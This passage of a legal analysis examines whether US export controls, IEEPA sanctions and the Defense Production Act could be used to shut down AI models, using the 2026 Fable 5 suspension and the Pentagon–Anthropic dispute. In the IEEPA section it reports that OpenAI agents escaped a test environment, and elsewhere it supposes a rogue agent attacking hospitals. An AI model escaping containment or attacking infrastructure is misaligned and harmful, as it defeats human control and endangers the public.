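The regulations cover two kinds of export that could matter here. An ordinary export is sending an item out of the country. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled blueprints to a German colleague in Ohio, for example, counts as an export to Germany. Lutnick's letter covered both kinds, and it applied to foreigners living in the United States because of the deemed-export rule.

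The case for the government starts from the scope of export controls, which, as Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, have always covered software and intangible technology. Loveless describes a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability these controls exist to govern. If the law is meant to keep dangerous abilities from foreign adversaries, it should not matter much whether an adversary has a copy of the model or an account with the company.

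BIS's past statements are the main obstacle to that reading. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreign customers use software over the internet is not an export as long as they do not receive the technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry has relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

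Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument based on the meaning of "release". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that theoretical access to a technology does not count as receiving it, and that a brief look at an item may not either, because neither necessarily reveals how the technology works. A conversation with Fable likewise reveals very little about how Anthropic built it. The essay concludes that if access is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

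Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities this way. If a rival can reproduce a model from enough of its answers, selling access begins to look like handing over the technology.

The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can slowly work back from object code to the source code a programmer wrote, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Anthropic says distillation is already happening systematically. Still, distillation would be a better reason to limit bulk use of a model than to forbid a foreign user from asking it a single question.

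Rozenshtein has suggested the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. The user clearly receives the answer, so this avoids the argument over release. But Lutnick's letter applied the licence requirement to the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer. A control on dangerous answers would also not restrict most uses of Fable, unless the government could show that Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

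The regulations also exempt software that its maker has published or widely distributed. According to the Harvard essay, this gave Anthropic a plausible defence, since Fable was available to the public. But the defence is in tension with the argument about release, because if Fable's users never received the model, it is hard to argue that Anthropic had published it. The company would probably do better to argue that it had not exported anything.

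By contrast, the government would have a strong case if it limited its order to the weights. Giving them to a foreign national is much closer to handing over blueprints. Rozenshtein notes that such an order would hardly affect customers, who don't have access to the weights. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

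The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would amend the 2018 Act to let BIS control remote access to an item as well as its export. Like Rozenshtein, Mayer Brown infers that legislators thought BIS did not have this power, whereas Lutnick assumed in his letter that it did.

The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and judges usually give little weight to one chamber's later view of an older statute. The history is stronger evidence when combined with BIS's advisory opinions, because the agency and the House seem to have read the law the same way until June.

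The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If it became law, it would settle the argument about cloud access, but it would cover only remote access to items that the export regulations already control. Commerce would still have to show that an AI model is one of them.

### How far courts can review such an order

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company might still have struggled to overturn it, because the 2018 Act exempts most Commerce actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act. Commerce does not have to ask for public comment, and a company cannot ask a judge to set an order aside merely because it is arbitrary or badly explained.

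A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic won on its claims that the government had retaliated against it and had given it no chance to respond (*Anthropic v. DoW summary judgment order*, 2026). The second claim is weaker in a real emergency, when courts often allow the government to act before a company can respond. Bullock also raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

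A company can also claim that officials acted entirely outside their powers (an ultra vires claim), but this is hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged Commerce's decision to put it on an export blacklist over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that it could hear the claim despite the exemption, but it required the company to show that Commerce had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. The company could not do so and failed to get an injunction. A plaintiff who argues that a conversation with an AI model is not an export may have the better reading of the law and still lose under that test. The major questions doctrine could help such a plaintiff.

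### The Legion LegalTech case

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on June 23. The San Jose, California, company makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company told the federal court in Washington that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because it could not win back the ground it was losing to competitors. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

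Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded every statute the government could rely on. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers the major questions argument the most important part of the complaint, because the Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs four months earlier. Legion also invoked IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, in case the government turned to that statute.

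The court never ruled on Legion's claims. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

If Legion had continued, the government would probably have called the case moot, meaning that no dispute was left for the court to decide. Legion could have replied that a defendant cannot usually end a case just by stopping what it was doing if it remains free to start again, and that Lutnick had said in his second letter that he might adjust the restrictions. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay for a long test case.

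Future orders will probably also end before a court can rule on them. Even the steel companies in 1952 waited 55 days for the Supreme Court's decision, and the June order lasted only 18. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more to gain from a quick settlement than from a victory months later. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in this position may do better to negotiate than to sue. If they all do so, the government can keep using a doubtful power without having to defend it in court.

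### Since June

No second is-informed letter against an AI model had become public by early December 2026, though BIS sends these letters confidentially. No court has decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

The power has had an effect even without another letter. On June 26, the day the government eased the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release, and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". One person familiar with the June order had already told Axios that it was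 effectively a licensing regime.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the same complaint from a free-market point of view, arguing that the letter amounted to the compulsory approval the executive order had disclaimed, with even less procedure. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies, and Republican Keith Self asked Kessler whether Congress should be examining BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

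### What an export order can reach

The June letter was extremely effective against an American company that runs its own model and obeys the order. One cabinet secretary signed it, and the models were offline less than five hours after it arrived.

A similar order may not cause another worldwide shutdown, because this one depended on Anthropic's inability to sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can sort its users could obey such an order and keep serving Americans, including American criminals. Export law is also poorly suited to stopping an AI agent that runs on servers in Virginia and breaks into hospitals in Ohio, since nothing in that case has to cross a border or reach a foreign national.

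Published weights are largely beyond export controls, in law as well as in practice, because the exemption for published software covers them much more clearly than it covers Fable. Commerce could try to act before publication, while the weights are still on the company's computers. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said that by the government's reasoning in June, it could not allow anyone to publish an open model as capable as Mythos. A letter might stop an American company from publishing one, but it would not bind a Chinese company.

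In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Amazon's report said Fable had found, and it wrote the same code to exploit one of them. Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout the 18 days.

Frequent use of the power could make this problem worse. William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls encourage buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He has seen this happen with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable without notice in June have a similar reason to move to models that American officials cannot shut down.

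## Sanctions powers: IEEPA from TikTok to the tariff ruling

Export controls mainly cover American technology that foreigners want. When the danger comes from a foreign company's technology, a president is more likely to use the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977 and which is the basis of most American economic sanctions. Presidents have used it to freeze foreign governments' bank accounts, to block imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and, in 2020, to try to remove two Chinese apps from American phones.

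### What an IEEPA order needs

An IEEPA order has to meet five conditions:

1. The president has declared a national emergency about the threat in question. A new threat needs a new declaration.
2. The threat is "unusual and extraordinary", endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy, and comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
3. The order concerns property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and it applies to people or property under US jurisdiction. Treasury's sanctions rules count contracts and services as property.
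4. The order does something that the Act's list of verbs allows. A president may, for example, investigate, regulate, compel, nullify or prohibit a transaction.
5. The order does not regulate anything the Act exempts, "directly or indirectly". The exemptions cover personal communications that transfer nothing of value, humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and the import or export of "information or informational materials".

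The exemption for informational materials has caused presidents the most trouble when they have used IEEPA against technology. Congress added it in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 Congress extended it to any "format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to the list of examples, which does not mention software.

IEEPA is well suited to fast government action. The president should consult Congress beforehand where possible and must report to it immediately afterwards, but does not need its approval. Since 2001 the president has been able to block property while officials are still investigating. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order risks a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Those who obey in good faith are immune from lawsuits, so a cloud company that cut off a customer under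 an IEEPA order would not owe damages.

### Iran and the Supreme Court's deference

Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran on November 4, 1979. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States. Dames & Moore, an American engineering firm, sought about $3.4 million for studying sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant. It obtained a court order holding some Iranian banks' property as security. In January 1981, to free the embassy hostages, Carter agreed to cancel all such orders, return Iranian assets and send Americans' claims to an international tribunal.

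In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the whole arrangement. It held that IEEPA's powers to "nullify" and "compel" allowed the president to cancel the court orders and move the assets. The Court also reasoned that frozen property would be a poor "bargaining chip" if private creditors could tie it up. IEEPA did not authorize the president to suspend the claims themselves, but the Court upheld that too, because Congress had long tolerated presidents settling such claims with foreign governments.

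The justices ruled within weeks of taking the case because Iran could have treated the agreement as broken after July 19. They warned repeatedly that the decision was narrow, but government lawyers were still relying on it in 2025 to defend tariffs.

### The 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat

On August 6, 2020, President Trump signed orders against two Chinese-owned apps: ByteDance's TikTok, a video app with more than 100 million American users, and Tencent's WeChat, a messaging and payment app with 19 million. The orders relied on an emergency Trump had declared in May 2019, in Executive Order 13873, over foreign adversaries' influence on communications technology.

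The Commerce Department listed services that American companies could no longer provide, but neither order made it illegal to use an app. App stores had to stop offering WeChat on September 20 and TikTok a week later. Bans on hosting the apps and carrying their traffic would make them useless even to people who had already installed them. The commerce secretary said WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes".

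Judges blocked both bans before they took effect. The WeChat ruling came first, on September 19, after hearings on three consecutive days. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the users on First Amendment grounds. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for WeChat, partly because China blocks Facebook and WhatsApp. One plaintiff ran a mental-health charity that served about 400 clients through the app, most of them elderly or with little English. The court accepted that China posed a serious security threat, but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. The government could have barred the app from official devices instead. The court was not persuaded by the users' IEEPA argument at that stage.

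Courts blocked the TikTok bans because of IEEPA's exemptions. Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard argument on September 27 and blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start at 11:59 p.m. On October 30, Judge Wendy Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania blocked the remaining bans, which were set for November 12, in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by three people who earned money from their videos. The government appealed, so Nichols issued his own injunction on December 7 in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020).

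Both judges concluded that the government was probably regulating informational materials indirectly, but they used different tests. According to ASIL Insights (2021), Beetlestone focused on the effect of the restrictions, although the government insisted that it was regulating only dealings between businesses. She found that Americans would lose a way to exchange videos with about 600 million people abroad.

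Nichols asked what the government was trying to achieve. Commerce's memorandum said the aims were to stop China from getting Americans' data and to protect Americans from Chinese propaganda. It described the data as including text, images, video and audio, which are informational materials. Nichols compared the ban to closing the *New York Times*, which might be lawful under IEEPA if the reason were that the paper smuggled drugs with its newspapers, but not if the aim were to stop the news.

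This difference could decide whether a court upholds an order against an AI model. If the president banned a Chinese model because criminals were using it to hack hospitals, the order's aim would be to stop the hacking. It would have a fair chance under Nichols's test but a worse one under Beetlestone's, since users would still lose access to the model's answers.

Nichols also found that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily, in breach of the Administrative Procedure Act. Trump had separately ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by November 12. Commerce thought a complete sale would remove the danger, yet it scheduled the full ban for the same day whether or not a sale went through. The government argued that courts could not review the bans, but both judges disagreed because the bans were separate from the emergency declaration. A company therefore has more grounds for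 challenging an IEEPA order than an export-control letter, because the Administrative Procedure Act mostly does not apply to such letters.

TikTok had been gaining 424,000 American users a day, and users who move to a rival app seldom return. Nichols concluded that even a brief shutdown would do damage that winning the case later could not repair. An AI company facing a shutdown could point to similar harm.

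President Joe Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had ruled on them.

### TikTok from the 2024 statute to the sale

IEEPA's exemptions limit the president, but Congress can write a law without them. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok would risk penalties of up to $5,000 per user. House members introduced the bill on March 5, 2024, and Biden signed a revised version 50 days later, which was quick for Congress but almost four years after Trump's order.

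TikTok sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2024. The Supreme Court heard the case on January 10, 2025 and upheld the law unanimously a week later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but did not apply their strictest test, because the government's concern about data was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. They held that keeping China from collecting data on 170 million Americans justified the law. The law also let TikTok continue under a new owner, the option Commerce had neglected in 2020.

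The government won the case under the new statute because of its concern about data. The same concern had weakened its case under IEEPA, because the data consisted of people's words and videos.

TikTok went offline in the United States late on January 18 and returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised that its suppliers would not face penalties. On January 20 he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump did not do so. He signed four more orders that year, and TikTok stayed online.

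The sale closed on January 22, 2026. A new joint venture took over the American business, with Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each holding 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit. It licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture, although the law forbade continued cooperation over the algorithm. Trump had already determined that the deal qualified under the law, which left that decision to the president.

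A law that both parties supported and every justice upheld thus went unenforced for a year because the president did not want to enforce it. Courts offered little help, since hardly anyone could show that TikTok's continued operation had injured them personally. Congress could face the same problem with an AI shutdown law, because even if it authorises or requires an order, it cannot make an unwilling president act in time.

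The threat of heavy penalties still deterred private companies. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, almost a month after Trump's first order, and restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. A company with billions of dollars at stake may obey a statute that the president is ignoring, at least for a while.

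### Kaspersky and the supply-chain rules

Executive Order 13873 also created a slower way to ban foreign technology. The order lets Commerce prohibit transactions in communications technology designed, made or supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Under Commerce's 2021 rules, officials investigate and send the company a provisional decision. The company has 30 days to contest it or propose safeguards. Commerce then consults other agencies and publishes a final decision with reasons. The rules mentioned AI and machine learning.

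Commerce first used this procedure to ban a company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, after an investigation of more than two years. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer and receives constant updates, so a government that controlled the supplier could steal data or install malicious code. Kaspersky offered safeguards, but Commerce explained in writing why they would not be enough. New sales had to stop on July 20 and updates on September 29. Existing users could keep using the software without penalty. Kaspersky talked of legal action but closed its American business that summer.

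Commerce had avoided its main procedural mistake of 2020 by hearing the company and considering alternatives to a ban. Antivirus software was also easier to ban. People don't use it to exchange films or news, so the exemption for informational materials was much less of an obstacle. Because the executive order rests on IEEPA, banning a chatbot would raise the exemption again, however careful the procedure.

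Commerce can use the same authority against a whole class of products. In January 2025, ten months after asking for public comment, it banned certain Chinese and Russian software from new internet-connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. These timetables suit a lasting danger from a known supplier, but they would be far too slow for an AI system that was already attacking computers.

### What the tariff ruling changed

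In February 2025 Trump began using IEEPA to impose tariffs, which no president had done before. He relied on the power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. A year later, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that this power does not include tariffs.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that regulating something ordinarily means controlling it by rules, which does not include taxing it. The government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. Its reading would also have made part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the Act covers exports as well as imports and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The majority counted nine verbs in IEEPA's list of powers and read each as a distinct way to sanction foreigners or to control Americans who deal with them.

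The dissenters thought this made little sense. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes them pointing out that nobody disputed the president's power to stop all imports from a country. They argued that he should therefore be able to take the milder step of charging a tariff. The majority answered that a tax is a different kind of measure from a ban, so the Act does not cover it just because it is milder.

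This reasoning does little to weaken the legal basis for a simple shutdown order. "Prohibit" is one of IEEPA's verbs, and presidents have always used the statute to ban transactions. The ruling is a bigger problem for more unusual orders, such as telling a developer to retrain its model or hand over the weights for government testing. The president would have to rely on "regulate" or "direct and compel", and nobody knows how far those words extend, because the Court declined to say what else "regulate" covers. The majority also treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the power did not exist, and an order to redesign an AI model under IEEPA would invite the same objection. *Dames & Moore* would help the president less than before, since the majority called it "exceedingly narrow".

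The ruling's timing may matter as much as its reasoning, because whether a challenger gets quick relief can decide the practical outcome. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but judges suspended those rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided. In the TikTok and WeChat cases, the injunctions took effect immediately and the bans were never enforced. Importers can at least seek refunds, but an AI company that lost a year of business would have no comparable remedy.

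### Applying IEEPA to three AI systems

How well IEEPA fits depends heavily on whether an American uses a Chinese company's chatbot, runs a copy of a Chinese open-weight model, or uses a system that an American company built and runs in the United States.

| What IEEPA requires | Chinese hosted model | Chinese open-weight model | American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared emergency | The 2019 declaration probably covers it | The 2019 declaration probably covers it | Probably needs a new declaration |
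| Foreign source of the threat | Yes | Yes, if the danger comes from how the developer built the model | No, unless foreigners are behind the danger |
| Foreign interest in property | Yes, the company's service | Doubtful once an American runs a free copy | Arguable, through foreign investors or customers |
| Permitted action | Prohibiting transactions | Prohibiting transactions | Prohibiting transactions that involve foreigners |
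| No exemption applies | Disputed | Unlikely | Disputed |

The Chinese hosted model is the best target for IEEPA. A president could bar American app stores, cloud companies and payment firms from dealing with the developer. But the servers in China would keep running, and Americans could still reach the website unless the order also required internet providers to block it.

The developer or its users would argue that the model's answers are informational materials. In *Marland*, Beetlestone discussed a 2011 case in which a man had sold chemical-engineering software to Iran. The appeals court in that case allowed the government to regulate material made to order for one customer, but not material produced for a wide audience. Beetlestone put TikTok's videos in the protected group. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, so the government could argue that its answers are made to order. That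 argument would be harder to make in Washington, where Nichols criticised the Treasury regulation behind the distinction.

The exemption for personal communications is less likely to protect a chatbot. Nichols read it as covering messages unless something of value passes between the people communicating. A paying subscriber gives something of value to the company that supplies the answers. Free users do not, but a court might doubt that a conversation with a machine is a personal communication.

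The First Amendment argument would also be weaker than it was in the WeChat case, because Americans have plenty of other chatbots. The 2024 TikTok law would help a president little. It allows him to name other apps that a foreign adversary controls, but only after public notice and a report to Congress, and the owner then has 270 days to sell. It also covers only apps on which users can see what other users post, and most people use a chatbot alone.

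Open weights would be harder to restrict, because an American company that downloads a free Chinese model and runs it on its own machines may have no further dealings with the developer. The government could argue that the developer retains a foreign interest in the model because it owns the copyright and only licenses the model to users, but that is a weak basis for a ban. IEEPA's exemption for informational materials is a bigger obstacle, because the weights are a single file that anyone can download, much closer to a published book than to made-to-order work. If an order survived these objections, it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model and businesses from selling products built on it. Like the Kaspersky ban, it would leave existing copies running.

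The first problem with using the American system is the source of the threat. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in the summer of 2026, the danger came from an American company's own experiment. If foreign spies were misusing an American model, the president could declare an emergency, and judges would be reluctant to question the declaration. But the natural order would then be to cut off the spies rather than shut down the model. Trump used IEEPA in roughly this way in January 2021, when he told the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers.

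A president might instead rely on foreign ownership, since OpenAI's large shareholders include SoftBank of Japan and the phrase "any interest" is broad. But a foreign shareholder would satisfy only the property condition and would not make a domestic accident a foreign threat.

The June export-control letter concerned foreigners' access to an American model, and Harvard Law Review considers whether the government could have used IEEPA instead. IEEPA would have been easier to use in one respect, because sanctions can apply to services, and those against Russia already cover some cloud services. Officials would not have had to argue that a conversation with Fable was an export. But they would have faced IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which export-control law lacks. Executive Order 13873 would have been a poor fit because Trump designed it to keep adversaries' technology out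 of the United States. Treasury, which runs most sanctions, also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

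## The Defense Production Act and government purchasing power

IEEPA requires a foreign threat, but an AI emergency may well start with an American company's own product. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has no such requirement. Congress passed it early in the Korean War so that the president could make factories fill military orders before civilian ones. Because the act was written to promote production, it is poorly suited to stopping a technology, although one of its powers comes close to allowing that. The government can also refuse to buy a technology, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's models in 2026.

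### What the Act allows

Four of the Act's powers could matter in an AI emergency:

1. The government can place a priority order, which a company has to accept and fill before its other orders.
2. The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.
3. Officials can demand information from companies, with a subpoena if necessary. In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing, listed by Newsroom America.
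4. Officials can bring competitors together to make a voluntary agreement. Companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits.

The president can use any of these powers without declaring a national emergency. The Act's definition of national defence covers energy, homeland security, emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure protection, as well as the armed forces. In October 2026 President Trump announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidise industries they favour.

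The original Act also let the government requisition property, under the procedure that Truman's lawyers called too cumbersome in the steel case. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with its powers over prices, wages and labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

Most of what remains is temporary too. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and let it lapse in October and November 2025. Agencies could not award new priority contracts during the lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress then extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. A stopgap spending law signed in early September extended it again, to December 11, 2026 (Congressional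 Record, 2026). An official who planned to use the Act in an AI emergency could therefore find that the necessary powers had lapsed.

### Whether it can order a halt

The allocation power is the most promising basis for a shutdown. Under the Commerce Department's regulations (15 C.F.R. part 700), officials can allocate by directive, an order requiring a company to do something or refrain from doing it. The regulations mention stopping production, prohibiting the use of particular facilities, and diverting facilities to another purpose. A directive telling a cloud company to stop running an AI model would fit that wording.

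The government once used a similar wartime power to close an industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to stop work, so that their miners and machinery could go to mines producing copper and other metals for the war. The owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The Supreme Court reasoned that the government had only stopped the owners from working the mines and had not taken the mines from them.

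The Board closed the gold mines because it wanted the resources they were using, not because it thought gold was dangerous. Allocating something ordinarily means dividing it among competing uses. Suppose a rogue AI agent is running in a data centre in Virginia. Commerce would be allocating the agent's machines if it gave them to a military cyber-defence team. But if it ordered the operator to switch the machines off and leave them idle, the operator could argue that this was not an allocation.

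Commerce would reply that the Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that its regulations expressly let it prohibit a use. The first point is strong if the agent is attacking hospitals or the power grid. The second is weaker than it used to be, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. The regulations also contain limits that would hurt the government's case. Commerce may allocate only when priority orders cannot meet a defence need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption, and it may not make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Shutting down a company's main product would be hard to reconcile with that last limit.

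The Act bars the president from using these powers to control the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without appreciable hardship. An order about one model in one data centre would probably not trigger this restriction, but an order taking chips away from every frontier model might. The restriction mentions only materials, so the government could argue that it does not cover computing capacity rented out by a cloud company as a service.

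The government could probably lawfully allocate computing capacity away from an AI system if it needed the capacity for defence, but the legality would be doubtful if it only wanted the system to stop. Officials might try to avoid this problem by placing a priority order for all the machines a model runs on. The cloud company would have to serve the government first, so the model would lose its machines. Suppliers normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a priority order, but in some emergencies the deadline can be as short as six hours. But the government would have to pay for the machines, and a judge might ask what it was doing with them. A developer with several cloud suppliers could also move the model to another one.

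Neither method would do much about copies of open-weight models on private computers.

The Act would protect a cloud company from damages if it broke other contracts to comply with an order. In 1976 an appeals court relied on that protection when it overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million against McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late because military orders for the Vietnam War came first. Disobeying an order under the Act carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, which is milder than the penalties under IEEPA, but the government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

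An order under the Defense Production Act is also easier to challenge than an export-control letter. The Act exempts its regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on how agencies make decisions, but not from that law's provisions for judicial review, so a judge could set aside a Commerce directive as arbitrary.

The main reform bill would make a shutdown under the Act harder. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) has sponsors from both parties, and a committee sent it to the full House in April. It would allow controls on the civilian market only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public-health emergency. These controls could last a year, with one extension of up to 180 days. The president could use priorities and allocations only where "necessary", and no longer where merely "appropriate". All challenges would go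 straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which might produce a final answer sooner. The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $100,000 and renew the Act until 2031.

### How presidents have used it since 2020

In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators. Less than two weeks later, the government signed a contract with the company for 30,000 ventilators.

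A month after the ventilator order, as outbreaks among workers were closing large meat plants, Trump signed an executive order giving the agriculture secretary authority under the Act to keep meat and poultry processors running. The order did not command any plant to open, and the secretary used persuasion rather than directives. When workers' families sued Tyson Foods, the company argued that it had acted under federal direction and that the cases belonged in federal court. Two appeals courts disagreed, because encouragement from officials did not amount to an order. An AI company that shut down a model after a phone call from the White House could have similar trouble showing that the government had made it do so.

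The closest thing to a prohibition also came that April, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to make exporters hold shipments of masks, respirators and medical gloves while it decided whether Americans needed them more. The government had hardly used the power since the Cold War. The agency did restrict companies, but its purpose was to keep useful goods in the country, much as the War Production Board had wanted the gold miners' labour.

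In 2022 a shortage of infant formula followed the closure of an Abbott factory in Michigan. President Biden used the Act to give formula makers priority for ingredients and other supplies.

Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied the Act's information power to software developers. Companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power had to tell the government about the training, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This reporting duty could not have stopped a model, but officials who receive such reports learn about dangerous abilities before they have to decide on a shutdown. Another president could restore the duty without waiting for Congress if the Act was in force.

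### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already using Claude when it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national-security customers but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which bases its account on a later court opinion.

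The Pentagon threatened that if Anthropic refused, it would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He refused on February 26.

The Pentagon never tested the second threat in court. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two bans were regular terms. The government could have replied that Claude already existed and that Anthropic only had to drop two clauses from a contract. That reply would have been weaker if Claude's training also made it refuse such work, because Anthropic would then have had to build a different model.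 An official who wanted to use the Act to have a dangerous model retrained would face the same difficulty.

Hegseth carried out the first threat. On February 27 he announced a ban, and on March 3 he signed a formal determination that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

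The company's two suits concerned different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
| First ruling | March 26: the judge granted a preliminary injunction | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
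| Next step | The government appealed against the injunction in April | Anthropic was considering further review |

Judge Lin's August ruling covered the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott as well as the Pentagon's own purchases. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record the government submitted to justify these measures "slim".

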